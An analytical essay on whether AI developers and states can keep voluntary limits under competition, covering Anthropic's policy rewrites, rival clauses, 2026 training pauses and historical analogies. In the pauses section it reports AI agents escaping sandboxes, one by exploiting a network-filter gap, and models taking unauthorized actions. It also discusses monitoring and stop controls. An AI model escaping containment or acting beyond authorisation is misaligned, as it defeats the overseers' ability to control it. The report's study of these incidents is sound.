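The boundary of familiar outcomes also moves as people judge new ones, rather like the safety knowledge in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A restricted firm is then one that always paces itself. If people reached verdicts at only a tenth of full speed, the thresholds of 5% and 10% in the example above would rise to 9% and 18%. The slower people are to judge new things, the more frightened firms must be before restraint can last. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety never stops advancing, so their model doesn't cover questions that people never settle, where a restricted firm would wait forever.

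Restraint by one firm may also achieve less than it does in Gan's model. In the model, a lab that almost stops its research removes most of its own contribution to the danger, and the world gets 27% of the benefit of a common rule. If a restricted firm's customers buy the same strange product from a rival instead, the outcome happens anyway and the benefit could be close to zero. The benefit would be larger if rivals couldn't make the product themselves, or if each additional seller made the world noticeably stranger.

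The end of the race may be an unfamiliar outcome. Gan's takeoff period ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it is far from clear that people have a settled view of a world with such an AI. If the limit covers the AI's existence as well as what it does for customers, a restricted lab can't finish the race until people have settled their view of that world, however fast it works. If the limit covers only what the AI does for customers, the lab can finish alongside its rivals and falls behind only when people don't know how to judge the winning product.

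## What have AI developers done when restraint became costly?

No leading AI developer has promised to restrict its systems to familiar outcomes. Several have promised to stop or slow down if their AI became more dangerous than their safeguards could handle, and those promises are the best available evidence of how voluntary limits hold up under competition. This evidence applies only partly to a limit on unfamiliar outcomes, because the promises cover dangers that nearly everybody already knows how to judge, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.

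### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the longest record. In September 2023, it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, explains that under such a policy a developer announces what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. Even then, METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks.

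Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

The promise always had an exception. A footnote in the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely soon. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in persuading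 the US government to act.

The first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the third level of safeguards for some of its models. These protect mainly against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons, and include classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic later reported that it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost. In the same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements, which no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that too few employees could carry out such a theft to affect the risk much.

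### The rewrite of February 2026

The higher levels would have been much more demanding, and Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

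Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the new version. The thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some safeguards might be impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described RAND's highest security standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

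Anthropic kept the third-level safeguards as a commitment of its own, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which the old policy would have required at a higher level, became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. It met at least one of these goals about three months early, completing an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

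The promise to delay survived in an appendix about competitors, which describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the company believes it has a significant lead |
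| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The first two commitments to delay thus apply only when Anthropic is far ahead or all of its serious rivals are careful. That excludes a close race with a careless rival, where unilateral restraint would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. The commitments also don't apply until a model is "highly capable", which in version 3.0 meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

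Anthropic can still go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, by arguing that its own models add little to the risk from rivals' models. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report containing it. The company must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The April 2 version stated that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the April 29 version gave the trust power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, the company redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July 8, keeps the April 2 statement and says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing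 to make its models safer.

Version 3.4 changed the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably in part because research has been automated. Steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic share its fully unredacted risk reports with as few as 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance.

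### Critics and defenders of the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. According to a critic who replied to the post on LessWrong, Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

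The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as the abandonment of many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. He also asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to the earlier promises. A company can attract employees and goodwill by announcing a voluntary limit years before the limit puts it at a disadvantage, and it may keep much of what it gained if it then drops the limit.

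Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They worried most about losing the promise to pause, because a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act. They also feared that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

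Williams and Freund changed their minds partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and partly because the alternatives looked worse. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that Anthropic admit its constraints openly. Still, they thought a company that sees the problem as one of collective action should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

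The analysis also describes a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals' were weak. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to the same safeguards, but under the new one Anthropic no longer has to explain publicly why it is lowering its standards.

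### Did competition force the change?

Anthropic's account mixes two explanations. One is that competition made the promise too hard to keep. The other is that the promise was badly designed and the company would have been right to replace it even without rivals.

The design did have problems unrelated to competition. The thresholds were hard to measure, and fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid for systems several generations away. The old policy also gave the company an incentive to overlook danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. These problems justify replacing lists of safeguards with published arguments about risk, as Anthropic did, but not dropping the promise to pause, because a developer can base a pause on an argument as well as on a checklist.

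The appendix suggests that competition was the reason for that part. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead, so it apparently still thinks a pause would be right if no rival were close. But the policy describes a race that Anthropic expected, and the company reported no large losses from the safeguards it already had. The rewrite therefore shows that fear of falling behind can lead a company to drop a promise before anyone has measured the losses from keeping it.

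A simple calculation shows how that fear works. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, imagined a lab that gives the world an 80% chance of a good result if the lab moves fast and leads, and 60% if somebody else does. Suppose, in addition, that pausing would raise the 80% to 90% but would lose the lead with probability q. The pause is worthwhile if

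0.9(1 − q) + 0.6q > 0.8,

which means that q must be below a third. If the lab trusted its rivals more and put their figure at 75%, it would accept a risk of up to two thirds. A short pause might meet either condition. A permanent limit that made losing the lead nearly certain would meet neither.

Whether a lab stops therefore depends heavily on how much better it thinks it is than its rivals, and a lab is a poor judge of that. If several labs each believe they are the careful one, all of them will conclude that they shouldn't stop. Anthropic has argued publicly that a pause by a single lab would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions (Quartz, June 2026).

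In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to a related part of Anthropic's strategy. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants it to lead so that others copy its good practices, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz answers that this draws others into a race toward more powerful AI as well as one toward better practices, and that the practices are still far from adequate. If that is right, Anthropic's own progress created some of the pressure that made the old promise hard to keep.

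### Clauses about rivals at other labs

Other developers tied their safeguards to their rivals' behavior before Anthropic's rewrite. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may have changed.

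The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. They would protect society only if all the relevant organizations took similar steps, and the company's own adoption might depend on whether others did.

A rule that developers must stay better than their worst rival keeps them from sinking to that rival's level, but one reckless developer can still lower everyone's standards. The rule would be even weaker in a limit on unfamiliar outcomes, because a restricted company could follow a rival into selling the hypothetical pain implant if it added a slightly better warning label.

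### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, leading labs began to pause anyway. On August 18, OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test a system. It also moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company planned to pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

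The second halt lasted from September 20 to October 1 and went further. An AI agent assigned to look up information found a gap in its sandbox's network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it within another three. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, abandoned the training run in question, and warned that it might pause again.

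OpenAI also held back a product. On September 28, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Of these cases, this is the closest to a system restricted to familiar outcomes, since OpenAI held back a more capable model because of what the model might do. But breaking into computers is a familiar wrong, and the company had to decide only how likely it was.

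Anthropic, too, had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after its models took unauthorized actions during security tests, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. It also wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

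On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety work, and it might extend the delay if progress was too slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry must slow down.

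A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned how much Anthropic was giving up, wondering whether it had just finished the first stage of training another model and would have spent the next weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an insider might expose it. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's original schedule.

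### What did the pauses cost?

No public estimate seems to exist of how much revenue or market share OpenAI lost through its pauses. The immediate loss was probably small. The September pause affected only internal development, so customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services. Earlier that month, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for GPT-6 Astra was straining its computing capacity, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Any processors that the pause freed could have served paying users.

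The lost research time, 11 days plus whatever work had gone into the abandoned run, mattered more. In Gan's race model, if one of three otherwise equal labs falls 11 days behind, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3% to 32.7%. Anthropic's six weeks would lower it to 31%. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Gan's figures may understate the loss.

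Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint. Rumors that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could have raised the price on their own, and investors may also have read the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be.

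OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at about the same times, in the summer and again in the autumn. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. When two close competitors stop for similar periods, neither falls far behind the other, although both lose some ground to a lab that carries on. A restricted firm would not have this protection if its rivals accepted no limit.

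Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice. Anthropic also refused to drop certain limits on military use in a dispute with the Pentagon, though that pressure came from a customer, not a competitor. One company's restraint can also spread to others. After Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the industry.

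### Why a permanent limit is different

A pause sets a lab back once, but a lasting limit could set it back further every year. In Gan's model, if a limit put a lab six weeks further behind each year, its chance of the prize would be 31% after one year, 23% after five and 15% after ten. A company could easily bear the first year's loss and still have good reason to drop the limit later, so a limit's lasting one year may be weak evidence that it will last ten.

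OpenAI has adopted some restrictions that don't end with the pause. In November, it announced that it trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Models that can't go online may learn less about using the internet, and this disadvantage would last as long as the rule. If a rival gained from live access, OpenAI's decision to keep or drop the rule would be much better evidence about lasting limits than either of its pauses. That evidence would still be about how a company trains its AI, not which outcomes the AI may bring about.

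Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Amodei proposes that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a company would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

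Safety pauses also have a trigger and an end, which a limit on unfamiliar outcomes would lack. When an agent gets out of its sandbox, an alarm goes off and engineers can close the gap and restart, but no alarm goes off when an AI designs a strange new product. Vagueness was already a problem for Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons, and it would be worse here because the limit would depend on how settled people's judgment is. A company with a profitable product would be tempted to decide that people were already used to it. If it resisted, it would have to wait for the public to make up its mind, and extra work by its safety team could not guarantee when that would happen.

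## Would states be forced to drop the limit?

A limit on unfamiliar outcomes might be even harder for states to keep than for firms, because a firm that falls behind its rivals may go bankrupt, while a state may lose a war. But states rarely disappear, and several have held back from a powerful technology for decades without suffering much.

### When competition forces a choice

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, studied this problem in a doctoral thesis and a 2015 article on technological determinism, the family of theories that say technology has its own power to shape society. Historians who study single inventions in detail usually reject these theories because they find people at every step who could have chosen differently, but scholars who study whole centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both groups can be right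 about the scale they study.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe explained how competition connects the two scales. Any group can decline a new technology, but if another group adopts it and gains money or military strength, the rest must eventually follow or lose resources to it. Wars are rare, but governments expect them and adapt in advance. Britain, for example, long kept local power stations, which suited its ideas about local democracy, but switched to a national grid when the extra cost became too high in wartime.

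This pressure forces a society to change only under certain conditions:

- At least one group adopts the technology.
- The technology gives that group an advantage in something the groups compete for, such as money or military strength.
- The advantage is large enough to outweigh whatever the others gain by abstaining.
- The group with the advantage can reach the others, through trade or war, and chooses to do so.
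- The adopters' own way of life is sustainable. A society that ruins its environment may win for a while and then collapse.

Dafoe says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, so some of these conditions hold less often than they used to. But the claim that a country is losing ground to an adversary can still push its politicians to act.

A state that restricts its AI to familiar outcomes faces competitive pressure to drop the limit only if unfamiliar outcomes bring wealth or power that familiar ones don't, and a rival can use that wealth or power against it.

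### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe's main historical example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. The best-known version comes from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, Japan's weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese abandoned guns for more than 200 years. Dafoe tells a similar story, in which the shoguns gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the country eventually lost the technology.

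In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated their cannons, demanded that Japan open itself to trade, and said he would return the next year with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe concludes that Japan could go its own way only as long as the West chose not to interfere. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom.

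Japanese historians reject much of Perrin's account, and Enomoto (2018) gathers their evidence in *Giving Up the Gun?*. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the warrior class owned 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the remaining rebels, but the next lord gave them back in 1639.

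Villagers used the guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. The authorities registered the weapons and severely punished people who used them in private fights. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither side would shoot at the other, even during protests. Enomoto therefore thinks historians should ask why people with so many guns used them so little against each other.

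Still, the shoguns did restrict gun making. The blogger lupusyonderboy (2021), in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Alexander Astroth's argument that the shogunate deliberately stopped people from making and improving guns, and that peace alone doesn't explain the decline. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes guns as a common, domesticated part of life in the period. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but about 500 a year by the end of the century. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns, most of them old, remained in circulation.

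Japan kept the guns it knew and mostly stopped developing new ones. This is closer to a limit on unfamiliar outcomes than a complete ban on guns would have been, although the shoguns' aim was to control their subjects. The policy did Japan very little harm for two centuries, because one government restrained all the lords and no foreign power attacked.

Perry then exploited Japan's weakness, but the restrictions on guns probably explain only a small part of that weakness. His advantage came from steamships and heavy cannons, which Japan lacked the industrial economy to build. China never gave up guns, and it still lost a war to Britain in 1842. Japan's experience is good evidence that an isolated country can fall dangerously far behind, but weak evidence of how much a country is weakened by restricting a single technology.

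### The ban on biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned such weapons for its members, including the Soviet Union, but didn't provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet Union broke the ban on a huge scale. In the early 1970s, it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president,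 admitted the violation in 1992.

The Soviet Union thus secretly used the United States' restraint to gain a lead of almost 20 years, but it is hard to find any benefit it got from this lead. It never used the weapons against the United States, and it collapsed in 1991. The United States lost little because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also slow and unpredictable, and American officials worried that developing them further would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. In Dafoe's terms, one side adopted the technology but gained no usable advantage.

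An unrestricted AI could be much more useful to a state than anthrax. It might speed up research, manufacturing and military planning, so a secret lead in AI could matter in almost every contest between two states. Restraint on biological weapons also had support that a limit on unfamiliar outcomes would lack, because most people already found spreading disease on purpose abhorrent. The Soviet violation is still relevant in one respect, since a state that kept the limit might not find out for many years that its rival had broken it.

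### Europe and genetically modified crops

The European Union's resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops is the closest of these cases to a limit on unfamiliar outcomes. Scientists had found little evidence of harm, but many Europeans were unsure what to think of plants with genes from other species. The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban the cultivation of crops that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so. The only GM crop European farmers grow on any scale is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

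In a 2014 analysis of 147 studies, the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average. The gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe has probably given up less. If GM crops would increase Europe's farm output by 10%, the restriction would cost less than 0.2% of total output, because farming makes up less than 2% of the EU's economy. If that loss doesn't grow, Europe would remain slightly poorer than its rivals but wouldn't fall further behind.

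Rivals did take some of the business. European livestock eat roughly 30 million tonnes of imported soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly from GM plants grown in North and South America, so Europeans eat meat from animals raised on crops that most European farmers don't grow. The restriction changed where farmers planted GM crops more than how many the world grew. Similarly, a state that kept its own AI companies from selling something strange might end up importing it.

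The United States, Canada and Argentina also complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals of GM crops. The ruling didn't bring GM crops to most European fields. Shoppers disliked them, subsidies protected farmers from competition, and no country's defense depended on growing them. But in December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules. Supporters thought this would help European plant breeders compete.

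### Fear of a rival's lead

Governments are likely to treat AI as a technology they can't let rivals dominate, more like Perry's steamships than like maize. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and claimed that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else. His administration also opposes regulation, arguing that it could cause the country to fall behind competitors.

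Chinese leaders also talk about catching up. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China had to face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. But a few months earlier, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned the World Economic Forum about unrestrained competition, comparing AI without safeguards to a car without reliable brakes.

Neither country's statements are evidence that the United States is behind, or that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if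 it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on advanced chip sales to China. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describes the story of such a race as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to benefit from it.

The Soviet Union denied having a biological weapons program while running the largest in the world, so China's public statements don't rule out a secret project. But states can also overestimate a rival. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and some forecasters predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By September 1961, US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, and it went on to build 1,000 missiles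 of one type alone.

Fear can make a government accept dangers that it would otherwise reject. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

Suppose a government assigns a value of 100 to winning an AI race, 90 to nobody racing, 50 to a rival's victory and 0 to a loss of control. If it races, it wins unless it loses control. If it holds back while its rival races, the rival has a 10% chance of losing control and otherwise wins, so holding back has an expected value of 45. The government will then race as long as its own chance of losing control is below 55%.

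If a government thinks there is only a 20% chance that its rival is racing, holding back is worth 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 90 = 81, so it will race only if the danger is below 19%. How much danger it will accept therefore depends heavily on what it believes about its rival. Such beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues argue that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel forced to start if Americans keep behaving as though it were.

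Some people see the danger as a reason to race. The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead to spend extra time on safety. Anthropic's revised policy, which promises a delay mainly when the company is clearly ahead, rests on a similar idea. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States finished, that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. A lead makes restraint easier, but a government that has raced for one may not want to give any of it up.

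Restraint is also fragile because states will disagree about what is safe. If ten states independently judge a dangerous project and each has a 10% chance of deciding that it is acceptable, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. Disagreements about unfamiliar outcomes would probably be even wider. If a superintelligent system escaped human control and became the dominant power, the result would be very unfamiliar, even if the state that built it had accepted the limit.

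However, a restricted state only has to keep a rival from dominating it. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, a nuclear-armed state could fall far behind and still be safe from conquest, much as the sea protected Japan. A state without nuclear weapons or a strong ally would have less protection, and even a nuclear power could lose trade and influence.

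### Pressure from a developer's own government

A government can also pressure developers in its own country. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defense work.

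Anthropic stood to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and business with other defense contractors, although the dispute also attracted new customers. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said this agreement also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, so it isn't clear how much more freedom the Pentagon gained by changing suppliers.

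The Pentagon had issued parallel designations under two laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to reconsider (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

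According to reports, neither court relied on evidence that China or any other rival had gained from Anthropic's limits. So a developer may have to choose between its limit and its government's business even when no foreign competitor has overtaken it.

Anthropic's two conditions also differ in how closely they resemble a limit on unfamiliar outcomes. Mass surveillance is a familiar wrong that many people judge by the example of past police states. A war fought largely by machines that choose their own targets is much less familiar, and a system restricted to familiar outcomes might well have to refuse to take part.

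The appeals court's reasoning could hurt restricted systems more than losing any one contract. If a developer can make its AI refuse some tasks, an army has reason to worry that the AI will refuse others during a battle. The developer could set the limit before delivery and let the army test it, but it would have to keep updating the limit as what counts as familiar changes. Each update would give the developer the kind of influence over the model that the majority treated as a security risk.

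## Could agreements or laws remove the disadvantage?

A restricted firm loses business only if somebody else sells what it won't, so a rule that bound all its competitors would remove the disadvantage. Whether competitors could set up such a rule depends partly on what they want.

### Rivals who would agree and rivals who would not

Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves everybody worse off than they could have been. Two countries in an arms race, for example, build weapons to match each other, though both would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. Coordination can solve this problem because neither country wants the waste, though they may find it hard to trust each other.

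The other problem is a conflict of values. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose locusts race across the universe against AI systems that want to make paperclips. When the locusts reach a galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip makers want to turn their galaxies into paperclips, so they could agree among themselves to go slower and waste less. The locusts have no reason to join them, because they like burning resources. They wouldn't sign an arms treaty either, because they enjoy building weapons. Their opponents can't copy their strategy without destroying the resources they are competing for.

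The only remaining option against locusts is to prevent people from creating them or to stop them from becoming strong. Carlsmith mentions enforced limits on reproduction, space settlement, technical progress and military power, and finds them scary. The enforcers would need great foresight and would have to manage conflicts among themselves. Supporters of control tend to imagine the version they would like best, but they might get a totalitarian one, or a stagnant one with "the vices of guilds and monopolies".

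Carlsmith still thinks that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on locust-like values. One commenter on the talk is less worried, putting the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, in which case settlers could keep what they had claimed. On that estimate, leaving the locusts unconstrained would on average lose only about 20% of the future's value.

AI companies aren't locusts. They want profit, so a large enough fine can stop them. But even ordinary companies don't always gain from mutual restraint. Take two drug companies that could both sell the hypothetical pain implant, with invented annual profits in millions of dollars:

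| | Both keep the limit | Only one sells the implant | Both sell the implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The implant only takes customers from other treatments | 500 each | 700 for the seller, 200 for the other | 400 each |
| The implant also attracts new patients | 500 each | 800 for the seller, 400 for the other | 600 each |

If the implant only takes customers from other treatments, each company is tempted to sell it, but both earn more if neither does, so they would welcome a rule that bound them both. If it also attracts new patients, both earn more without the limit, and neither would sign an agreement to keep it. The implant in the earlier example sold better because it worked for more patients, so it fits the second case. A government would then have to impose the limit on companies that don't want it.

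A limit on unfamiliar outcomes is harder to agree on than a limit on speed, which would benefit all three AI labs in Gan's race model.

### What a common rule would need

To protect restricted firms from unrestricted rivals, a common rule on familiar outcomes would need four things:

- a test of familiarity that outsiders, such as inspectors and judges, can apply without relying on the company's opinion
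- a way to detect breaches
- coverage of every serious rival, including foreign ones
- a penalty larger than the competitive gap, after allowing for the chance of escaping it

The fine needed to make cheating unprofitable depends heavily on how often and how quickly inspectors detect it. In the first row of the table, a company that secretly breaks the limit gains $200 million a year. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must be more than $800 million. If they also take three years to discover it, the fine must be more than $2.4 billion.

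Violations would be fairly easy to detect in anything a company sells to the public, since everybody can see a new implant on the market. They would be much harder to detect if a company used an AI system in its own research, or if an army used one in secret, much as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program.

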